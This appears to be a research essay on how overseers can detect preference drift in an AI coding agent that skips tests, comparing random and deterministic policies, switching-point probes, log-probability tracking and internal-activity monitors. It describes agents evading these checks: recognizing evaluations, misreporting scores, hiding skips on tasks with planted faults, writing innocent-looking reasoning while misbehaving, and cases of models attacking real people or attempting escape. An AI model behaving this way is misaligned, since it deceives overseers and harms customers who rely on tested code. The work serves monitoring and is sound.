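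This also makes drift easier to detect on a fixed set of test tasks. If the agent's probabilities haven't changed, it will skip the tests on exactly the same tasks every week, so a single new skip shows that something has changed. With 200 such tasks at a temperature of 1, the overseer should expect about one new skip after a week of drift and 14 after ten weeks. With fresh draws, detecting one week of drift takes 33,000 tasks in each group. This precision requires the agent to calculate its skip probability exactly the same way each time, since a change in temperature would also produce new skips.

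The main weakness is that people could reword a request to get a new draw. If the program used the text of a request instead of a ticket number, changing a comma would be enough. Someone who tried 25 versions of a request, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Ticket numbers are harder to manipulate, but a contractor could still close a ticket and open another. The program could instead group requests by meaning, but people would then look for wordings that fall into a different group.

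Even with perfect grouping, rewording a request can change the model's probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of answering harmfully rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the most effective paraphrase. To prevent this, the program would have to fix the probability for the whole group as well as the random number.

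Tied draws also make a lucky success permanent. A contractor who finds a ticket that escapes testing can keep adding code to it and expect the same result. Changing the secret key every few months would limit this, but it would also give everybody a new draw.

### Uncertain acts and predictable totals

A random policy makes single acts harder to predict but leaves totals fairly predictable. In week 0, nobody can predict whether the T = 1 agent will test a particular task, but it will probably skip between 4 and 15 test runs that week. If its preferences stayed the same for a year, it would probably skip between 450 and 540. The deterministic agent is predictable on each task until it switches. An operator who has to plan for repairs may prefer the random agent, but a customer with one important task will not, because an accurate annual total doesn't help predict whether the agent will test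 that task.

Totals are this predictable only if the draws are independent. Expected totals are also no reassurance about rare disasters, because if the expected number of deleted databases is 0.01 a year, any given year will have either no deletions or a catastrophe.

Random action also makes an agent harder to audit. If an agent is supposed to run every test, a single skipped run shows that something is wrong, but an agent that skips tests at random may have followed its rule exactly. An agent with bad intentions could skip the 4.7% of test runs its rule allows but choose the tasks where it had hidden a fault. To prevent this, a separate program should make each draw and log the agent's stated probability of skipping, the random number and the action. An auditor can then check that the three agree, and that the stated probability isn't higher on tasks with hidden faults.

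Auditors also need to test random agents more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single answer with the most common label among five. The two labels matched for 98.7% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.

Randomness also makes failures harder to reproduce. If the coding agent skips a test run 4.7% of the time, a developer would need about 21 attempts on average to see it happen again. Saving the random number helps, but it may not be enough for a language model. Even at a temperature of 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five of Larsen's runs for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Larsen suggests the likely cause is small rounding differences when a graphics chip processes several requests together. The decisions were more stable than the wording, since Qwen's label stayed the same for about 91% of requests.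 Developers should therefore save the agent's complete output so they can study a failure without reproducing it.

Another objection is that a random agent treats similar cases differently. Two customers can submit almost identical code on the same day, and only one gets it tested. People often accept a lottery when there isn't enough of something for everyone, such as places at a popular school. Tests are not scarce in this way, and the customer who loses the draw goes without one only so that the overseer can measure the agent.

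Using the same draw for every task in a project would treat similar tasks alike, but one bad draw would leave the whole project untested. If the agent's 200 tasks came from 20 projects, the overseer would also have only 20 independent draws a week to detect drift. The operator could avoid much of the unfairness by asking customers to agree to occasional skipped tests, or by running the skipped tests later.

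### Are small early failures worth having as warnings?

Some people think early failures are useful as *warning shots*, which are failures small enough to survive but alarming enough to make people act. This idea came up in a 2026 LessWrong discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, which proposes training AIs to be cautious about their own resources. If such an AI had bad goals, it should prefer revealing them for a modest but certain payment over a risky attempt to seize power.

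A critic called Ryan objected that people might be better off if AIs made attempts that were very unlikely to succeed. A failed attempt would be much stronger evidence than a deal in which an AI reveals its goals in a laboratory. Risk-averse AIs might also do nothing until they were powerful enough to win.

Elliott Thornley, who defended the proposal, replied that these warnings are dangerous to collect. In his illustrative figures, a risk-neutral AI would make an attempt only if its chance of success was above 1%. At that level, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is almost 10%. An attempt would also have to get quite far before it convinced anyone, and by then it would probably be more likely to succeed. Even so, people might dismiss it as one company's mistake. Thornley argued that anyone with access to a risk-averse AI could instead test it directly by giving it some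 money, promising that it would face no consequences, and telling it to donate the money to a particular charity. An AI with bad goals would keep the money. Forethought gave a similar answer to a reader who worried that cautious AIs would rule out warning shots.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. Ryan said he would probably choose risk-averse AIs overall, perhaps with some risk-neutral ones for experiments. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which evidence people would take seriously.

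The record so far gives some reason for pessimism. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AIs have already tried to escape from their servers in laboratory tests, and calls the response "a collective shrug". It suggests that these incidents were easy to dismiss because they were rare and took place in contrived settings. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that a disaster warns only people who already understand what it would mean. Its author refuses to hope for a disaster and recommends explaining the risks from existing evidence.

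The coding agent's skipped tests are a much less dangerous warning than an attempt to seize power, but a random policy gives each skipped test an innocent explanation. An operator who knows that 9 skipped test runs a week are normal may attribute 15 to chance, and later 24. The operator would find it much harder to explain away a deterministic agent's first skipped test.

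## Measuring preferences without random action, and what concealment does to each method

An agent that always takes its top-ranked option avoids the drawbacks of random action, but on identical tasks its logged choices stay the same until its top-ranked option changes. To detect drift before then, the overseer can compare the agent's choices across different tasks, deliberately vary how much the agent gives up by testing, or read numbers that the model computes before it acts.

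### Letting the tasks supply the variation

Let the gap on an individual task be d + e, where d is the average gap and e differs from task to task. A deterministic agent skips the tests whenever d + e is above zero. If e follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1 (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the share of tasks on which it skips is

P(e > −d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

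which is the softmax formula at a temperature of 1. The deterministic agent therefore skips 4.7% of test runs in week 0, 11.9% in week 10 and 26.9% in week 20, exactly as the softmax agent does. This is the economists' random utility model again, except that the random error comes from the work instead of the agent. If each week brings a fresh sample of tasks, the counts are as noisy as the softmax agent's, and the same sample sizes and CUSUM thresholds apply.

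However, the two agents skip different tests. The softmax agent can skip tests that it would much rather run, while the deterministic agent skips only where it most favours skipping. Whether customers are better off with the deterministic agent depends on why it favours skipping those tests. If it skips slow tests after trivial changes, customers lose little. But slow tests often belong to large, old programs, where a fault does the most damage, and skipping them would leave the same few customers without tests every week.

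This method needs only a log of tasks and actions, which any operator can keep, and it loses no tests beyond those the agent would have skipped anyway. But the overseer doesn't choose the spread. If the spread were logistic with a scale of 0.1, the skip rates would match those of a softmax agent at a temperature of 0.1, and the overseer would see almost nothing until week 25. An overseer who doesn't know the spread also can't convert a skip rate into a gap, and a change in the mix of tasks will still look like drift.

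A fixed set of varied test tasks removes the last problem and most of the noise. The deterministic agent repeats its choices exactly on such a set, so the overseer gets the precision of tied random draws without a secret key.

### Changing the price of testing

An overseer can also vary a single feature of a task and record where the agent's choice flips. Suppose the ordinary tests take 20 minutes and each extra minute adds 0.1 to the preference gap. When the tests take m minutes, the gap is d + 0.1(m − 20), which reaches zero at

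m* = 20 − 10d.

This *switching point* is 50 minutes in week 0, 40 in week 10, 30 in week 20 and 20 in week 30, when the agent becomes indifferent on ordinary tasks. It therefore falls steadily by one minute a week, even though the agent is deterministic and its everyday log shows no change for 29 weeks.

The overseer can find the switching point by bisection, which halves the range with each question and so takes far fewer tasks than counting random skips. Suppose the overseer knows in week 5 that the agent runs 20-minute tests and skips 84-minute ones. The agent would skip tests of 52 minutes, run tests of 36 and 44 minutes, and skip tests of 48 and 46 minutes. After these five questions, the overseer would know that the switching point lies between 44 and 46 minutes.

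Temperature doesn't affect the switching point, because the log-odds of skipping are [d + 0.1(m − 20)]/T, which is zero at the same m for every T. The overseer can therefore rule out a temperature change, which is the change that most easily imitates drift in a skip rate. But simple bisection assumes that the agent would make the same choice if asked again. At a temperature of 1 in week 5, a softmax agent would run the 52-minute tests about a third of the time, and the search would then continue on the wrong side of 52. With such an agent, the overseer should repeat the choice at several lengths and fit a curve.

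Experimental economists use a similar method with people. In *I Choose For You* (2026), participants saw lists in which the left option stayed fixed while the right one improved from row to row, and they marked the row where they would switch. Clicking one row filled in all the others, so each participant had exactly one switching point. An overseer of an AI agent should not force consistency like this, because an agent that switches back and forth as one option improves may not be following a single preference gap.

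Observing the agent's choices is also better than asking it to name its switching point. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model twice named the point at which it would switch between an earlier and a later payment, and gave different answers. When the user pointed this out, the model said it was calculating a likely answer, not recalling a fixed one.

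*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) instead infers what features such as a view or a higher floor are worth to a model by fitting a softmax formula to its choices at various prices. The estimates were broadly similar with prices in US dollars rather than Hong Kong dollars. In one run, however, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model appeared to prefer lower floors. An overseer would be wise to repeat the measurement with another kind of cost before acting on a surprising result.

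The switching point can fall because the agent cares less about faults or because it thinks they are less likely. Suppose it thinks a task has a 5% chance of containing a fault and values avoiding one at 100 units. Testing is then worth 5 units to it, so if it values each minute at 0.1 units, it will wait up to 50 minutes. The switching point falls to 40 minutes if the agent values avoiding a fault at only 80 units, or if it still values this at 100 but puts the chance of a fault at 4%.

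*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate such explanations. In simulations, choices under uncertainty revealed quite precisely how closely an agent followed its expected values, but hardly distinguished its beliefs from its values. Adding choices with stated probabilities makes the values identifiable in principle, but for the same number of choices it narrowed the estimates by less than 1%. The coding agent's overseer should respond to a change in either beliefs or values, since both lead to skipped tests, but better information may be enough to correct a mistaken belief.

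To use switching points, an overseer must be able to set tasks for the agent and control how long the tests take. The questions take few resources to ask, and nobody has to ship the resulting code. But an agent may notice that a test suite contains pointless delays, and it may respond differently to artificial delays than to real ones.

### Reading probabilities without acting on them

An operator could log a language model's probability of skipping on each task and still have the agent take the likelier option. The coding agent would then run every test until week 30, but its logged probability of skipping would rise from 4.7% in week 0 to 11.9% in week 10. Each reading would give the log-odds directly, without the noise of random draws. The log would also reveal the drift at a low temperature such as 0.1, where the log-odds would rise from −30 to −20 in the first ten weeks, long before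 the overseer could expect to see a skip.

An overseer can read a model's probabilities directly only if the provider reveals them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that requests a single token and compares its average log-probability over time. It uses averages because identical requests can return different values. The method can detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier audits. But a shift in a token's probability shows only that the model has changed. To measure a preference, the overseer has to choose prompts where the token stands for a decision, such as whether to run the tests.

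When an agent reasons before it acts, the final token's probability usually reflects a decision the agent has already made. The overseer can instead run a copy of the agent many times on the same task, disconnected from any real system, and measure the share of runs in which it decides to skip. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the *elicitation probability* of a query. A deployed agent could do what the majority of its copies chose, so customers would see none of the random variation.

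Jones and colleagues concentrate on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because these account for much of the risk when a model handles many queries. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the expected top score by the same amount. If the highest probability is about 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000, the line predicts 4.6% among 10,000 and 13% among 100,000.

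In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

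Another experiment more closely resembles the coding agent case. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then posed two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They estimated the share of instructions that would make the misaligned option more likely than the other, which is also the share under which a deterministic model would choose it. They could do this from samples in which none of the instructions had that effect. Their estimates were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Probabilities can therefore give some idea of how common a bad choice will be before anyone has seen one, though these were invented multiple-choice questions.

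Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to measure how close a model is to some undesired behaviour, and to forecast how much longer the deployment can safely continue. They did not test this. Their forecasts assume the model does not change as it is asked more questions, so identifying a rise caused by drift would require a separate comparison with a baseline.

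The maximum is also a noisy measure of drift when the tasks keep changing. With the logistic spread described earlier, the largest gap among 200 fresh tasks has a week-to-week standard deviation of about 1.3, equivalent to 13 weeks of drift, while the average gap has one of only 0.13. An overseer should therefore use the average to follow the trend and the maximum to see which kind of task is likely to cross first. The maximum doesn't have this problem on a fixed set of tasks.

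The main drawback of repeated runs is the computing time they take. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 30% takes roughly 100,000 ordinary samples. Angell's team reduced this number by sampling from an altered model, as described earlier. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It pauses the model partway through its answers, then gives more of the remaining samples to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Selecting those answers requires access to the model's internal activity, so an outside customer could not use the method on a closed model.

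An agent's probabilities are also harder to verify if they never affect what it does. A softmax agent samples its actions from its probabilities, so errors in them eventually appear as too many or too few skips. An agent that always takes the likelier option behaves the same whether its probability of skipping is 5% or 40%. An update could change that probability without changing any preference, and the overseer would have no actions to check it against.

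### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers who can inspect a model's internal activity can also look for drift before it affects the model's decisions. *Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in this activity that correspond to character traits. Nghiem and colleagues compared a persona vector for evil with their own monitor, which tracks seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. They fine-tuned four models and examined 468 saved versions, of which 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

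The evil vector missed 3.7% of these dangerous versions but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. The seven-trait monitor missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. This result depended on the statistical method that turned the seven readings into a prediction. A simple linear method missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%.

Measuring several traits works better than measuring one, partly because harmless training also changes a model's activity. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama's activity 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted only about a fifth as much misalignment, and none of the harmless runs crossed the danger threshold. An overseer who measured only how far the activity moved would probably have raised a false alarm.

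Such a monitor needs few resources to run but many to set up. Developers first have to train models that become misaligned, judge their answers, and fit the monitor to the results. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to a larger Qwen model without refitting it, it missed every dangerous version. Refitting reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, even after refitting. For the coding agent, the developer would therefore have to start from a version known to be sound, and would need a measurement specific to test-skipping, perhaps one that changes with the switching point.

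These readings can be worth the effort, because Kaplan found that they changed while a reasoning model's answers did not. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that neither outside evaluators of closed models nor customers have the necessary access.

Most of this work follows models during training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests a similar way to measure how far a model in use has moved from its usual character as an assistant. It also shows that limiting the model's internal activity can reduce such drift as it happens. An operator who limits the same activity that the overseer measures should expect a steady reading, even if the cause of the drift remains.

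### Models that recognize tests

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent does not adapt to the measurement, but that assumption is becoming harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

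A model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its results in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. A coding agent that mistook a test of carefulness for a test of speed might likewise skip more software tests than it would in real use.

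*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added a line to the start of the prompt, describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results seem to conflict with the previous point, but they may be consistent with it because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

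Developers can also look for test recognition inside a model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% in three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an overseer can't correct the test results.

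Even imperfect test recognition can make a measurement much less sensitive. Suppose the coding agent recognizes 90% of test tasks and keeps its skip rate on those at the original 4.7%. By week 20, its skip rate has reached 26.9% on real work but about 7% across all test tasks. Detecting the smaller rise would take about 1,800 tasks in each group, compared with 40 for the rise on real work.

### Why deployed actions are harder to fake

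An agent can give a reassuring answer in an evaluation while giving up almost nothing, then act differently in deployment. To hide a preference for skipping tests from its deployment log, it has to keep running them. In week 40, when the preference gap is 1, a softmax agent at a temperature of 1 would skip 146 of its 200 test runs. If it knew somebody was counting and kept the number at 9, it would run 137 tests that it would otherwise have skipped, so customers would still get their tests even though the overseer would miss the drift.

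This protection covers only the actions the overseer counts. The agent could keep its total number of skips steady but save them for the tasks where they matter most, or it could behave well on routine work until a rare decision with much higher stakes. A steady frequency is therefore much weaker evidence about the agent's preferences than about the counted behaviour.

A model's answers can also differ from its actions. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An overseer relying on those answers would have expected it not to attack. The model also often reasoned,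 on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

When possible, the overseer should therefore measure preferences from real work, including natural variation in how long tests take, and use artificial tasks as a check. The difference between the two measurements is also informative, and OpenAI has begun to track it, according to Hsu and Arnesen. If the coding agent skips 5% of tests in a sandbox and 15% on similar real tasks, it has probably either noticed the sandbox or drifted in a way that the sandbox doesn't capture.

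Switching points are probably the easiest measure to fake, because the agent only has to remember that it used to switch at 50 minutes and answer accordingly. Log-probabilities may be harder to control deliberately, but an agent that reasons first can settle on the answer it wants to give, and the probabilities will then reflect that answer. Internal readings depend less on what the model chooses to write, which is one reason Nghiem and colleagues use them. But they say their results give no guarantees about models that recognize evaluations or models with deliberately hidden behaviour.

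### How correction can spoil the measure

An honest agent can become hard to measure if its developers train it on the measurement. Suppose the skip rate reaches 11.9% in week 10, and the developers penalize skipping until the rate is back at 4.7%. They hope the penalty has returned the gap from −2 to −3. But training could produce the same rate by lowering the log-odds of skipping by a fixed 1 and leaving the gap at −2. If the old drift then continues, the agent will become indifferent in week 30, when its log-odds are still −1. The overseer will see a skip rate of 26.9% and expect indifference to be ten weeks away.

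The training does not favour the change the developers wanted, because both changes lower the skip rate equally. A third possibility is that the agent learns to skip only where nobody is counting skips. Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

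Developers can run into the same problem without any penalty, by testing many versions and keeping the one with the lowest reading. According to the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, such selection never removes a fault that the detector misses. It is safer to restore an earlier version and remove the cause of the drift, for example by deleting the notes from which the agent learned to skip. If developers have to retrain, they should keep at least one measure out of the process so they can check whether it improves too.

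### Why outside sampling needs honest scores

A separate program that makes the agent's random draws still needs a score for each option. If the agent supplies these scores, the program can guarantee only that the draws match them. An agent with a true gap of −1 that kept reporting −3 would skip 4.7% of test runs, and every check of the random numbers would pass.

The scores can be wrong even if the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone. Let p be the skip probability that results from its report. Its expected gain from skipping is p·d, so it does best to report a score that makes p as small as possible when d is negative and as large as possible when d is positive. An agent that only maximizes value would therefore exaggerate its scores and turn the softmax program back into a deterministic rule. Honest reporting is its best choice only if it also values the entropy of its actions, as in the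 derivation of softmax.

The designer can give the agent a better reason to be honest by asking for its switching point, the longest test it would wait for. A program then draws the actual length at random and runs the tests only if they are shorter than the stated limit. An agent whose true limit is 40 minutes but which states 50 will sometimes wait through 45 minutes of testing that it would rather skip. If it states 30, it will sometimes miss a 35-minute test that it would rather run. An agent that cares only about the task at hand therefore does best by stating its true limit. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

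An agent that also cares what the overseer concludes may accept the loss from misreporting. If lengths are drawn evenly between 20 and 84 minutes, an agent that states 50 minutes instead of 40 would hide ten weeks of drift and lose only about 0.08 units of value per task.
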